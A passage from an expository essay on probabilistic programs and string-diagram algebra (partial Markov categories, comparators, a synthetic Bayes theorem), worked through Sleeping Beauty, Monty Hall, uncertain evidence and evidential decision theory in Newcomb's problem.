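Halfers can avoid this by treating the colour as a reading from one waking picked at random. That waking is red with probability 1/n whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the colour is irrelevant and the answer stays at 1/2. The disagreement is again about a protocol, but Grünwald and Halpern's test can't settle it, because their framework assumes that the agent remembers everything she has observed, and the drug prevents that.

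Someone who reasons as if picked at random must also decide whom to include. Neal imagines a Prince who shares Beauty's room, wakes on both days whichever way the coin lands, and loses his memory as she does. If Beauty treats her current waking as a random draw from all of hers and the Prince's, the chance of drawing one of hers is 1/3 on heads (one of three) and 1/2 on tails (two of four). Her probability for heads is then (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5. If she also includes everyone else's wakings, her probability for heads is close to 1/3. Neal takes this dependence on whom she includes as a reason to reject the method.

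He also argues from betting. At each waking, Beauty can take a bet that wins her $2 on tails and loses her $3 on heads. At a probability of 1/2 for heads, a single bet is worth −$0.50, so it seems that a halfer should refuse it. But someone who always accepts makes an average of $0.50 per experiment, because tails pays her twice. A halfer can reply that she will choose the same way at both wakings, so accepting is worth 1/2 × $4 − 1/2 × $3 = $0.50 to her as well. The bet tests her probability only if both sides already agree on how she should count her choice at the other waking.

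The Prince's case provides a better argument for 1/3. When he wakes and sees Beauty awake, he should assign 1/3 to heads, since she is certain to be awake with him if the coin landed tails and has only an even chance of being awake with him if it landed heads. The program with *today* describes his position exactly, and halfers have no reason to object to using it for him, because he could have woken on Tuesday and found her asleep. Neal argues that Beauty has the same information as the Prince and should agree with him, and that it can't matter whether a curtain hides him or whether he is there at all. The halfer's remaining reply is that Beauty could never have found herself asleep, so her being awake may be evidence for him but not for her.

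## How do string diagrams express observation and Bayes' theorem?

In a program, a reader has to follow each variable from line to line to see what an observation can affect. A string diagram shows the same model as boxes for processes, connected by wires for the variables passed between them. Di Lavore and Román worked out an algebra for such diagrams in 2023, including a version of Bayes' theorem that can be proved by moving wires around. In *Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025) turn this algebra into a general language for inference and leave out the 2023 paper's sections on decision theory. They attribute many apparent paradoxes to ordinary notation, in which every probability is written "P" and readers have to guess which process and model it belongs to.

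### Wires, boxes and copies

Each box is a channel, a process that gives a probability distribution over outputs for each input. A box with no input wire is a distribution, such as the random placement of the car in Monty Hall. A wire between two boxes passes the output of one to the other, and unconnected boxes run independently.

A dot where a wire splits copies the value to both branches, and a dot where a wire ends discards it. Copying a value and then discarding one of the copies is the same as leaving the wire alone. The two copies are interchangeable, so copying either one again gives the same result.

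In Monty Hall, the host needs to know where the car is, so the car's wire splits. Reading from left to right:

```
[car] ──•───────────────── car's door
        └── [host] ─────── host's door
```

To get a number from a diagram, choose a value for each input and output wire, multiply the probabilities that the boxes give for those values, and sum over every possible value of the internal wires. For example, if a box g turns x into y, and copies of y go into boxes h₁ and h₂, the whole diagram is

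f(z₁, z₂ | x) = Σ g(y | x) × h₁(z₁ | y) × h₂(z₂ | y), summing over y.

In the Monty Hall diagram, the probability that the car is behind the right door and the host opens the left one is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. If we discard the car's output, its wire becomes internal and we sum over the car's three positions. The probability that the host opens the left door is then 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2.

Programs without OBSERVE lines correspond exactly to diagrams of this kind, with a wire for each variable and a box for each statement (Di Lavore et al., 2024). Two programs that differ only in the order of independent lines have the same diagram.

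### Copying a coin toss

Tossing a coin once and copying the result gives two heads or two tails, with probability 1/2 each. Tossing it twice gives four outcomes with probability 1/4 each. A box for a random process therefore can't move past a copying dot, but a box for an ordinary function can, because running the function twice on the same input gives the same output both times. Di Lavore and Román call a process deterministic if its box can move past a copying dot.

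A similar question arises with discarding. If nobody looks at the result of a coin toss, the toss might as well not have happened, so we can erase its box. But a process that can fail is different. A program that divides 12 by x still crashes at x = 0, even if it never uses the answer. A process is total if running it and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. These two properties distinguish four kinds of algebra:

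| Processes allowed | Can all of them be copied? | Can all of them be discarded? | Name of the algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that always work | Yes | Yes | Cartesian category |
| Random processes that always work | No | Yes | Markov category |
| Functions that may fail | Yes | No | Cartesian restriction category |
| Random processes that may fail | No | No | Partial Markov category |

### Markov categories and conditionals

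A category, in this setting, is a collection of processes together with rules for joining them. In a Markov category every process is total, and every process with two outputs has a conditional. This means that we can split the process into a marginal, which produces one output, and a conditional, which produces the other output from the original input and the output already produced:

f(y, z | x) = m(y | x) × c(z | x, y).

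Many mathematicians use "Markov category" without requiring conditionals, but inference depends on them.

The Monty Hall diagram produces the car's door first and the host's door second, but we can also start with the host's door. The host opens the left or the right door with probability 1/2 each. If he opens the left one, the car is in the middle with probability 1/3 and on the right with probability 2/3. Multiplying these probabilities gives the original joint distribution. For example, the car is on the right and the host opens the left door with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, as before.

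A Markov category therefore already contains the answer to Monty Hall, as the value of a conditional when the host opens the left door, but it has no box that does what an OBSERVE line does. Any box we attach to the host's wire has output probabilities that total 1 for each door he might open, so if we discard its output, the car still has probability 1/3 of being behind each door. The box could output "yes" if he opened the left door and "no" otherwise, but both cases would remain in the model. Di Lavore and Román give Newcomb's problem as an example. We can draw the forecast and the choice as boxes in a Markov category, but we can't then require them to match.

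### Allowing failure

A process that imposes a constraint must fail on the cases that violate it, so its output probabilities must be allowed to total less than 1. Partial Markov categories allow this and still have conditionals. The main example uses subdistributions instead of ordinary distributions.

Once processes can fail, discarding an output tells us something. If we run f on input x and discard the output, what remains is the number

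Σ f(y | x), summing over y,

which is the probability that f succeeds on x. Di Lavore and Román call it the "probability of failure" in the 2023 paper, but the formula they give beside it is the one for success, and the 2025 version has the right word. For a model with no inputs, this number is the validity. Normalisation needs no axiom of its own either, because splitting off the probability of success leaves a conditional that is the normalised process.

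The two versions differ in what they require of a conditional. A conditional can't always be total, because some processes have an output type with no values, and nothing can be certain to produce a value of that type. The 2023 version requires conditionals to be quasi-total, meaning that for each input they either certainly fail or certainly succeed. The 2025 version drops this requirement and instead defines the marginal as what is left after discarding the other output. Di Lavore and colleagues prove that conditionals then still succeed with probability 1 in every case with nonzero marginal weight. For finite lists of cases, the usual formula (divide the joint weight by the marginal weight, and fail if the marginal weight is zero) satisfies both definitions.

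Joining two quasi-total processes can produce one that isn't quasi-total. A coin toss always succeeds, and a step that passes heads and rejects tails either certainly succeeds or certainly fails on each input, but together they succeed half the time. Black-hole semantics, another way of joining processes, treats any chance of failure as complete failure. This keeps everything quasi-total, but it is useless for modelling what someone learns. In Monty Hall, observing that the host opened the left door would leave no cases, because the host might have opened the right one.

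### Comparators

The box that imposes an observation is a comparator. It takes two values, lets them through as one if they are equal, and fails otherwise:

μ(x | x₁, x₂) = 1 if x = x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise.

A partial Markov category with comparators is called discrete. Comparators have to satisfy these axioms:

- Swapping the two inputs changes nothing.
- When comparing three values, it doesn't matter which two are compared first.
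- Copying a value and comparing the copies is the same as leaving the value alone.
- Copying a value and comparing one copy with a second value is the same as comparing the two values and then copying what comes through. This is called the Frobenius rule.

A comparator for pairs must also compare the first members with each other and the second members with each other. The listed axioms, except the one about three values, match the three rules for OBSERVE.

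The full Monty Hall model compares the host's door with the fixed value "left" and discards the result:

```
[car] ──•───────────────────── car's door
        └── [host] ──┐
                    (=) ──•
            [L] ─────┘
```

The rule for reading diagrams still applies, with the comparator contributing a factor of 1 if the host opens the left door and 0 if he opens the right one. This gives a weight of 1/6 to the car being behind the middle door and 1/3 to it being behind the right door, the same as in the program.

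### Bayes' theorem by moving wires

Let p be a prior distribution over some unknown x, and let f be a channel that produces a result y from x. The Bayesian inversion of f, written f†, is a channel in the other direction that applies Bayes' rule to each result:

f†(x | y) = p(x) × f(y | x) / Σ p(x′) × f(y | x′), summing over x′.

In a diagram, f† is defined by the requirement that sampling x from p and then y from f gives the same joint distribution as sampling y first and then x from f†. Since f† is a special case of a conditional, it always exists in a partial Markov category.

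Di Lavore and Román's "synthetic" Bayes theorem relates this channel to the comparator. Someone draws x from p, passes a copy through f, and observes that the result is some fixed value y. According to the theorem, this is the same as feeding y into f†, apart from a constant factor. The diagram at the top below is equal to the two separate pieces under it:

```
[p] ──•───────────────── x
      └── [f] ──┐
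               (=) ──•
          [y] ──┘

is equal to

[p] ── [f] ──┐
            (=) ──•
       [y] ──┘

[y] ── [f†] ──────────── x
```

The proof has three steps:

1. By the definition of f†, we can sample the result first and the unknown second. In the new diagram, the sampled result splits into two copies. One goes into f† to produce x, and the other goes to the comparator, which checks it against y.
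2. The Frobenius rule lets us copy y instead of the sampled result. One copy of y goes to the comparator and the other goes into f†. This is allowed because the two values are equal whenever the comparison succeeds.
3. Since y is a fixed value, copying it is the same as writing it down twice. No wire now connects the comparator to f†, so the diagram falls into two pieces. The piece with no output wire is just a number, the probability of observing y.

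We can check this numerically with a medical test. Suppose that 10% of patients are ill, that the test is right 90% of the time whether or not the patient is ill, and that a patient tests positive. In the diagram with the comparator, "ill" has weight 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and "well" has weight 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the separate pieces, a positive result has probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and f† gives each state probability 1/2. Multiplying 0.18 by 1/2 gives 0.09 for each state, so the two sides agree. Normalising removes the factor of 0.18, and the patient is ill with probability 1/2.

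"Synthetic" means that the proof uses only the axioms, without numbers. The theorem therefore also holds in settings without probabilities, such as the category of sets and relations, where a process only determines which outputs are possible. Observing the left door in a Monty Hall model of that kind leaves the middle and right doors as possible places for the car, which is correct but doesn't help the player decide whether to switch. Continuous quantities need a separate construction because two exact values match with probability zero.

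### When the evidence is uncertain

The third step of the proof fails if y is random, because copying one random value is different from drawing two. There are then two ways to update on uncertain evidence, and they can give quite different answers.

Suppose that the test strip is smudged and the doctor is 80% confident that it is positive. The patient's state and the true result have these joint probabilities:

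| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Negative | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Under Pearl's rule, the evidence is a predicate, meaning a box that succeeds with some probability for each result. Here it succeeds with probability 0.8 if the strip is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. The weights become 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.074 for "ill" and 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.234 for "well". They total 0.308, so the patient is ill with probability 0.074 / 0.308 ≈ 0.24.

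Under Jeffrey's rule, the evidence is a distribution over the results. The doctor works out the probability of illness for each result, then averages these probabilities using the evidence as weights. The probability is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5 given a positive strip and 0.01 / 0.82 ≈ 0.012 given a negative one, so the average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.012 ≈ 0.40.

Both calculations mix the rows of the table in the ratio 80 to 20. Pearl's rule mixes the raw weights and then normalises the result, whereas Jeffrey's normalises each row before mixing. This difference is also why it was unsafe to normalise the separate steps of a program. In the diagrams, comparing the test result with a random y gives Pearl's answer, and feeding the same random y into f† gives Jeffrey's. If y is certain, the third step of the proof is valid and the two rules agree, as Di Lavore and Román prove for every discrete partial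 Markov category.

The choice between Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's rule depends on what the doctor means by 80%. If she means that a smudge like this is four times as likely on a positive strip as on a negative one, Pearl's rule is right. Positive strips are uncommon, so the probability that this one is positive is only 0.144 / 0.308 ≈ 0.47. If 80% is her probability that the strip is positive after taking that rarity into account, Jeffrey's rule is right, and Pearl's would count the rarity twice. A program can handle the first case by sampling an imperfect reading of the strip and conditioning on it with an OBSERVE line, but OBSERVE can't directly express the second case.

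Jacobs (2024) writes in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* that people don't always clearly recognise the difference between Pearl's and Jeffrey's update rules. Pearl's rule has the advantage of making the evidence more probable than it was under the prior. In the example, the validity rises from 0.308 to about 0.375. The advantage of Jeffrey's rule is that it reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the evidence and the doctor's prediction. She would give a positive test a probability of 0.18 before the update, and a fresh test of the same patient a probability of 0.42 of being positive afterwards. This is closer to the 0.8 in the evidence, and the divergence falls from about 0.91 to 0.30.

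These properties don't settle which rule to use. In this example, Jeffrey's update raises the validity more than Pearl's does, to 0.45, and Pearl's also brings the prediction closer to 0.8, but only to 0.29. In the 2025 reworking, Di Lavore and colleagues note that Pearl's rule coincides with Bayes' theorem, but they call Jeffrey's rule "more mysterious" and leave it for further work.

### Comparing processes by size

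Equations alone can't express a claim such as "updating makes the evidence more probable", which is an inequality. Di Lavore, Román and colleagues (2025), in *Order in Partial Markov Categories*, add an order to the algebra. A process f is below a process g if we can get f by running g and then a test that may fail, where the test can look at g's input and output. For subdistributions over finite sets, this holds exactly when

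f(y | x) ≤ g(y | x) for every x and y.

Joining diagrams preserves the order, so if we replace one box in a larger diagram with a box lower in the order, the whole diagram becomes lower or stays the same. Adding an observation anywhere in a model therefore can't raise the weight of any outcome. In Monty Hall, the door on the right has weight 1/3 both before and after the host opens the one on the left, and only normalising raises it to 2/3.

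The order also helps explain why comparators fail on unequal values. Copying turns x into the pair (x, x). A conditional for this process takes the original x and the first copy, and must produce the second copy. If its inputs are equal, it must return that value. Copying never produces unequal inputs, so the conditional could return anything for them. The comparator is the conditional that fails on unequal inputs, which makes it the smallest in the order. The 2025 results connect the existence of comparators in general to the existence of least conditionals. One of the proofs needs quasi-total conditionals, a requirement that the other 2025 paper drops.

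Di Lavore and colleagues then prove, under some further assumptions, that updating increases validity. Their proof uses an abstract version of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the ordinary version is enough for finite cases. Let v(x) be the probability that the evidence holds in case x. The validity under the prior is the average of v. Updating multiplies the weight of each case by v(x) and rescales, so the new validity is

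(average of v²) / (average of v).

The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the new validity is at least as high as the old one. They are equal only if v is the same in every case with any weight, meaning the evidence gives no information about which case is true. For the smudged strip, v is 0.74 for an ill patient and 0.26 for a healthy one, and the formula gives 0.1156 / 0.308 ≈ 0.375, as before.

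### What "sound and complete" means

The 2024 programs and the diagrams with comparators are two notations for the same algebra. Copying, discarding and comparing are all short programs:

| Diagram element | Program |
|---|---|
| Copy x | RETURN(x, x) |
| Discard x | RETURN() |
| Compare x₁ and x₂ | OBSERVE(x₁ = x₂), then RETURN(x₁) |

Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román prove that their programs form the free copy-discard-compare category over a given signature. A signature lists the types of variable and the named boxes that programs can use. A copy-discard-compare category is any collection of processes with copying, discarding and comparing operations that satisfy the axioms above. "Free" means that the category contains everything that can be built from the signature, and that two programs are equal only if the axioms imply that they are.

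The proof uses the fact that once each named box has a meaning in some category, there is exactly one way to extend those meanings to whole programs that respects copying, discarding and comparing. If the rules of the language make two programs equal, their meanings are therefore equal under every interpretation, so the language is sound. It is also complete, meaning that the rules can prove any equation that holds under every interpretation. Programs themselves form one of these categories, so such an equation also holds there, and two programs are equal there only if the rules make them equal.

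This guarantees that rewriting a program by the rules won't change its answer, but not that the program fits the story. Both programs for Sleeping Beauty are legitimate terms of the language, and the theorem gives halfers and thirders no reason to prefer either. It also doesn't guarantee that conditionals exist, because they aren't among the axioms for these categories. The f† in Bayes' theorem may therefore not correspond to any program an author can write with the available boxes.

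The language is also incomplete for subdistributions in particular. For example, tossing a fair coin gives the same distribution as tossing it and then turning it over. The rules aren't enough to prove this, because "toss" and "turn over" are only names in the language, and under another interpretation the coin could be biased. Similarly, rewriting can't show that the car is behind the right door with probability 2/3, so a solver has to put in the numbers and calculate. Di Lavore and colleagues say that they could close this gap by adding the known rules for mixing probabilities, but the language would then apply to far fewer settings and would exclude continuous probability.

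## How can choosing an action be modelled as observing it?

Every model so far calculates what someone should believe after learning something. To recommend an action, a model also needs an agent whose actions affect the outcome, and a way to score those actions. Di Lavore and Román's 2023 method models the agent as another random process. To score an action, the solver supposes she has observed the agent taking it, and works out how good the outcome would be on average.

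### The general model and its rule

Di Lavore and Román build a decision problem from three boxes:

- The environment produces two things at random. The agent sees one of them, o, and the other, c, stays hidden.
- The agent is a channel that takes o and produces an action.
- The outcome box takes c and the action and produces a utility. It can fail, which lets it impose constraints from the story, such as a forecast that has to match the choice.

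```
[environment] ──── c ────────────────┐
      │                          [outcome] ──── utility
      └── o ── [agent] ── action ────┘
```

Their rule for evidential decision theory (EDT) is to do the following for each action x:

1. Add the observation that the agent's action was x.
2. Normalise the subdistribution over utilities that results.
3. Average the utilities.

The agent should choose the action with the highest average.

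Let w(c, o) be the probability that the environment produces c and o, a(x | o) the probability that the agent does x when it sees o, and f(u | c, x) the weight that the outcome box gives to utility u. After the first step, u has weight

Σ w(c, o) × a(x | o) × f(u | c, x), summing over c and o.

The comparator rules simplify this, much as they did in the proof of Bayes' theorem. If the comparison with x succeeds, the agent's output equals x, so the solver can feed x straight into the outcome box. The environment, the agent and the comparator then serve only to update the probability of c on the news that the agent did x. The weight becomes

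P(x) × Σ P(c | x) × f(u | c, x), summing over c.

Normalising cancels P(x), as long as P(x) is above zero. If the outcome box never fails, the average is the expected utility conditional on the action, which evidential decision theory (EDT) maximises. If the box can fail, the average is also conditional on the box's constraints holding.

The formal rule for EDT goes from an action to its average outcome. Di Lavore and Román describe it less clearly when they say that EDT prescribes "the action that we observe to have done in the best possible outcome". Taken literally, this means observing the best outcome and then reading off the action. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, that action would be two-boxing, because only two-boxers can get the best outcome, $11.

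The Monty Hall problem is a simple test of the rule. The environment places the car and has the host open a door, and the agent sees which door is open. The agent then sticks or switches with probability 1/2 each, and gets a utility of 1 for the car and 0 for a goat. Observing "switch" leaves a total weight of 1/2, of which 1/3 belongs to cases where the agent wins, so the average utility is 2/3. For "stick" it is 1/3. EDT therefore recommends switching, as does causal decision theory (CDT). The rule adds an observation of the action but not of the open door, so it averages over everything the agent might have seen. This doesn't change the recommendation when the host is fair, but it matters in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

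### Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing useful before it chooses, and the hidden fact is the forecast. Di Lavore and colleagues sample the forecast and the choice separately and then require them to match. With the labels used here, their program for scoring one-boxing is:

```
forecast ← UNIFORM{one-box, two-box}
choice   ← UNIFORM{one-box, two-box}
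OBSERVE(forecast = choice)
payoff   ← CASE (forecast, choice) OF
             (one-box, one-box) ↦ $10
             (one-box, two-box) ↦ $11
             (two-box, one-box) ↦ $0
             (two-box, two-box) ↦ $1
OBSERVE(choice = one-box)
RETURN(payoff)
```

To score two-boxing, the solver changes the last OBSERVE line and reruns the program. In the pairs below, the forecast comes first and the choice second.

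| Statement | Subdistribution after it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| forecast ← …, choice ← … | (one, one), (one, two), (two, one), (two, two): 1/4 each | 1 |
| OBSERVE(forecast = choice) | (one, one): 1/4, (two, two): 1/4 | 1/2 |
| payoff ← … | $10: 1/4, $1: 1/4 | 1/2 |
| OBSERVE(choice = one-box) | $10: 1/4 | 1/4 |
| or OBSERVE(choice = two-box) | $1: 1/4 | 1/4 |

After normalising, one-boxing is worth $10 and two-boxing is worth $1, so EDT recommends one-boxing. The 2023 program in Haskell reaches the same verdict.

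In the first two lines of the program, the forecast and the choice are independent coin tosses, so the predictor has no skill. It becomes accurate only afterwards, when the program deletes every case in which the forecast is wrong. This technique, called post-selection, generates all the cases and then keeps only those that satisfy a constraint. Someone could produce the records of a perfect predictor in the same way, by running a thousand games with a predictor that guesses at random and throwing away the 500 or so it got wrong.

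In Monty Hall, OBSERVE recorded something the player had seen. Here, the first OBSERVE line encodes a rule of the story, and the second encodes a supposed act, which the agent hasn't yet performed. The language has one operation for all three uses. That suits an evidential theorist, who judges an act by what she would expect if she learned that she had done it. A causal theorist would want a different operation for the second line.

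The program also doesn't use two of the four payoffs. The CASE table lists $11 and $0, but the first OBSERVE line has already removed the cases that lead to them. If $11 were replaced with a million dollars, the scores would still be $10 and $1. The causal argument for two-boxing depends on these two payoffs, so nobody could reconstruct it from what is left after the third line.

### A predictor with 80% accuracy

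Di Lavore and colleagues also model a predictor with "a 80% chance of predicting right". They replace the first OBSERVE line with a new variable and an observation of it:

```
correctness ← CASE (forecast, choice) OF
                equal     ↦ true with probability 4/5, false with probability 1/5
                different ↦ true with probability 1/5, false with probability 4/5
OBSERVE(correctness = true)
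```

The mismatched cases now survive with reduced weight.

| Forecast | Choice | Weight before | Weight after | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | 1/4 | 1/5 | $10 |
| one-box | two-box | 1/4 | 1/20 | $11 |
| two-box | one-box | 1/4 | 1/20 | $0 |
| two-box | two-box | 1/4 | 1/5 | $1 |

Observing either action leaves a total probability of 1/4, and normalising gives probabilities of 4/5 for a correct prediction and 1/5 for an incorrect one. The expected value of one-boxing is 4/5 × 10 + 1/5 × 0 = $8, and that of two-boxing is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 11 = $3. EDT still recommends one-boxing, but the difference in expected value has fallen from $9 to $5.

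If the accuracy is r instead of 4/5, one-boxing is worth 10r and two-boxing is worth r + 11(1 − r) = 11 − 10r. Both are worth $5.50 when r = 0.55, so EDT recommends one-boxing if r is above 0.55. The threshold is this high only because the open box holds a tenth as much as the closed box might. With the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, it is 0.5005.

The name "correctness" is a little misleading, because the variable behaves more like a report that the forecast and the choice match, from a witness who is right 80% of the time. Pearl's rule handles this kind of uncertain evidence, which multiplies the weight of matching cases by 4/5 and of mismatched ones by 1/5. If the variable instead recorded whether the forecast was right, observing that it was true would remove every mismatch and bring back the perfect predictor.

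### Which of the two priors matters

The program starts with a prior for the forecast and another for the choice, both uniform. Di Lavore and Román use the same two priors for their perfect predictor and call each of them "uninformative". To see what they contribute, let q be the prior probability that the forecast is one-boxing, and s the prior probability that the agent one-boxes. After the observation of correctness, the four weights are:

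| Choice | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| one-box | s × q × r | s × (1 − q) × (1 − r) |
| two-box | (1 − s) × q × (1 − r) | (1 − s) × (1 − q) × r |

Observing the choice keeps one row, and every weight in a row has the same factor of s or 1 − s. Normalising cancels it, so the scores are

EU(one-box) = 10 × qr / (qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)),

EU(two-box) = 1 + 10 × q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r).

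An agent that starts out 99% sure it will two-box therefore gets the same scores as one that has no idea what it will do, provided it normalises its averages. With a perfect predictor, a uniform forecast and a 1% prior for one-boxing, the unnormalised averages are 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.05 for one-boxing and 0.99 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.495 for two-boxing. An agent that compared these would two-box only because it expected to.

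This takes some of the force out of Levi's claim that nobody can coherently deliberate about an act while predicting it. The program does demand a prediction, but any positive number will do, and an evidential theorist can treat it as a placeholder. (At zero there is nothing left to normalise.)

The prior over forecasts doesn't cancel in the same way. If r is 1, the scores are $10 and $1 for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so Di Lavore and Román's uniform prior was harmless. Once the predictor can err, q stays in both formulas. At an accuracy of 0.8, the scores are:

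| Prior for "one-box" forecast (q) | One-boxing | Two-boxing | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.39 | $1.03 | two-boxing |
| 0.1 | $3.08 | $1.27 | one-boxing |
| 0.5 | $8.00 | $3.00 | one-boxing |
| 0.9 | $9.73 | $7.92 | one-boxing |
| 0.99 | $9.97 | $10.61 | two-boxing |

In the last row, the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the closed box is full. Observing that it one-boxes multiplies these odds by 4, and observing that it two-boxes divides them by 4. The results are 396 to 1 and about 25 to 1, or probabilities of 99.7% and 96.1%. The difference is worth $0.36, which is less than the certain $1 in the open box. In the first row, the odds are reversed, so the closed box is almost certainly empty either way and the agent again does better by taking the dollar.

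At this accuracy, EDT recommends one-boxing for any q between about 0.03 and 0.97. A more accurate predictor widens this range, whose upper end is about 0.999 at 99% accuracy, but no accuracy below 100% covers every prior. A uniform prior is the most favourable to one-boxing, because evidence changes a probability most when it starts near the middle. The 55% threshold is therefore the lowest possible, and at any other q the predictor must be more accurate before EDT recommends one-boxing.

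### What the 80% refers to

It may seem odd that EDT would two-box against a predictor that is right 80% of the time. The explanation is that the program with q = 0.99 doesn't describe a predictor that is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. Keeping the choice uniform, its probabilities correspond to these numbers in a thousand games:

| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes | Total |
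|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "one-box" | 792 | 198 | 990 |
| Forecast "two-box" | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 794 | 206 | 1,000 |

The rows show that 80% of the forecasts of one-boxing come true, as do 80% of the forecasts of two-boxing. An agent deciding what to do needs the columns, which show how often the predictor is right given each action. It was right about 792 of the 794 one-boxers but only 8 of the 206 two-boxers (3.9%). Two-boxers in this population nearly always leave with $11, so an evidential agent has good reason to two-box.

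People make the same mistake with medical tests when they confuse the chance that an ill patient tests positive with the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill. The two chances can differ greatly when one of the events is rare, and here a forecast of two-boxing is rare.

Even the 80% along the rows depends on the uniform prior for the choice. If one-boxing is also given a prior of 0.99, 99.5% of all the forecasts that survive the observation are right, though the columns keep the same success rates and EDT still recommends two-boxing. The program fixes only the relative weights, counting a matching case four times as much as a mismatched one. After post-selection with these weights, the predictor has correctly forecast 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers only if q is 1/2. Di Lavore and colleagues chose that value, so their scores of $8 and $3 are right on either reading, and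 a reader can't see the difference from the calculation.

The distribution q appears explicitly on the program's first line, but a reader checking why EDT one-boxes could easily overlook it, because a uniform distribution does not look like an assumption.

### Fixing the hit rate directly

An author who means that the predictor is right about 80% of the people who take each action can write that down without post-selecting on correctness:

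```
choice   ← UNIFORM{one-box, two-box}
forecast ← CASE choice OF
             one-box ↦ one-box with probability 4/5, two-box with probability 1/5
             two-box ↦ one-box with probability 1/5, two-box with probability 4/5
payoff   ← CASE (forecast, choice) OF …
OBSERVE(choice = one-box)
RETURN(payoff)
```

The scores are again $8 and $3, and now they don't depend on any prior, because the prior for the choice cancels as before and the program has no separate prior for the forecast. The threshold accuracy is 55% in every case.

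The two hit rates needn't be equal. If the predictor is right about a share h₁ of one-boxers and h₂ of two-boxers, one-boxing is worth 10h₁ and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10(1 − h₂). EDT therefore recommends one-boxing if

h₁ + h₂ > 1.1.

This condition covers every case so far. Two hit rates of 0.8 add up to 1.6, so one-boxing wins easily. In the thousand games above, the hit rates are 0.997 and 0.039, which add up to less than 1.04. A predictor that always forecasts two-boxing has hit rates of 0 and 1, which also fall short.

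Some philosophers already state the problem in this form. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, Gallow describes an evil genius who wrote you a cheque for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would hand over £1,000, and for £1,000 if not. You are 60% sure that she predicted paying if you pay, and 60% sure that she predicted keeping the money if you keep it. Gallow adds that the genius's reliability doesn't depend on what people do. Under EDT, these two numbers are enough to value paying at £599,400 and keeping the money at £400,600. Gallow also complains that the contributors use the name "Newcomb's problem" inconsistently, and reports that José Luis Bermúdez applies it only to cases where EDT and CDT disagree. By that definition, the post-selected program with q = 0.99 isn't a Newcomb problem, although it has the same payoffs and the same "80%".

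Adding a prior for the forecast to the second program can't give both versions at once. If the hit rates are 80% and the agent one-boxes with probability s, the overall probability of a one-box forecast is 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s. This always lies between 20% and 80%, so it can't be 99%. Wolpert and Benford (2010) make a general argument of this kind in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* They imagine two players, Fearful and Realist. Fearful assumes that the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast given the choice, and that the player fixes the probability of each choice. Realist assumes that the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast outright, and that the player chooses independently of the forecast. Wolpert and Benford prove that these assumptions conflict. If the hit rate is the same for both actions and above 1/2, a player's choice can be independent of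 the forecast only if the player is certain to take one particular action.

They also sketch a variant in which the player first picks which of the two games to play. Against a perfect predictor, Fearful's game is worth $10 at the stakes used here. Realist's game is worth 10q + 1 dollars to a two-boxer, so it is better when q is above 0.9. The better choice again depends on a prior over forecasts that isn't specified in the story.

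Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, because Fearful's assumptions conflict with Realist's at almost any error rate. They are right about the conflict, but accuracy still matters to an evidential agent, who should switch to two-boxing if both hit rates fall below 55%. Their claim to have resolved the paradox also seems too strong. A causal theorist can accept Fearful's 80% hit rates as correct evidence about the forecast and still two-box, because she denies that this evidence should guide her choice.

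Hoang (2020) proves a similar result in a different formal setting in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*. The player believes that the predictor reasons by Bayes' rule from everything the player knows and possibly more. Whether one-boxing is best then depends on the player's prior about the predictor's extra data.

The direct encoding samples the choice before the forecast, although the predictor moved first. Wolpert and Benford note that if the arrows in Fearful's model stood for causes, the choice would influence the forecast, contrary to the story. The arrows in these programs don't stand for causes. A programmer could also follow the order of the story by sampling the forecast first and then the choice given the forecast, which splits the same joint distribution the other way. With a uniform choice, the forecast is also uniform, and the choice matches it with probability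 4/5. Each of the four cases has the same probability in both programs, so an evidential agent computes expected payoffs of $8 and $3 for the two actions from either program.

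## What if an action has probability zero, or no probability at all?

In the programs for Newcomb's problem, the prior probability of an action cancels when the solver normalises, so its size doesn't affect the action's score. This works only if the prior is above zero. Take the program whose CASE table fixes the predictor's hit rates at 80%, and change its first line so that the agent is certain to take both boxes:

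```
choice ← two-box with probability 1
```

The line OBSERVE(choice = one-box) then removes every case. The validity is 0, so there is nothing to rescale and the expected utility of one-boxing is undefined. An agent that gave one-boxing a one-in-a-million chance would score it at $8 and two-boxing at $3, so it would one-box. The agent that is certain it will two-box can calculate only the $3 for two-boxing, so it two-boxes, as it expected to.

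An agent with no firm view about its choice can run into the same problem. If it is sure that the predictor forecast two-boxing and is never wrong, then observing one-boxing again leaves no outcome with positive probability.

Di Lavore and Román define normalisation by an equation that doesn't determine the missing number. If a process is certain to fail, both sides of the equation are zero whatever its normalisation is, so one-boxing could be worth $0 or $10 without breaking any axiom.

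### Small probabilities and basic conditionals

One fix is to give every available action some small positive probability ε. The agent can then score all its actions, and ε cancels out of the scores. But the modeller also has to decide what the unlikely action would be evidence of.

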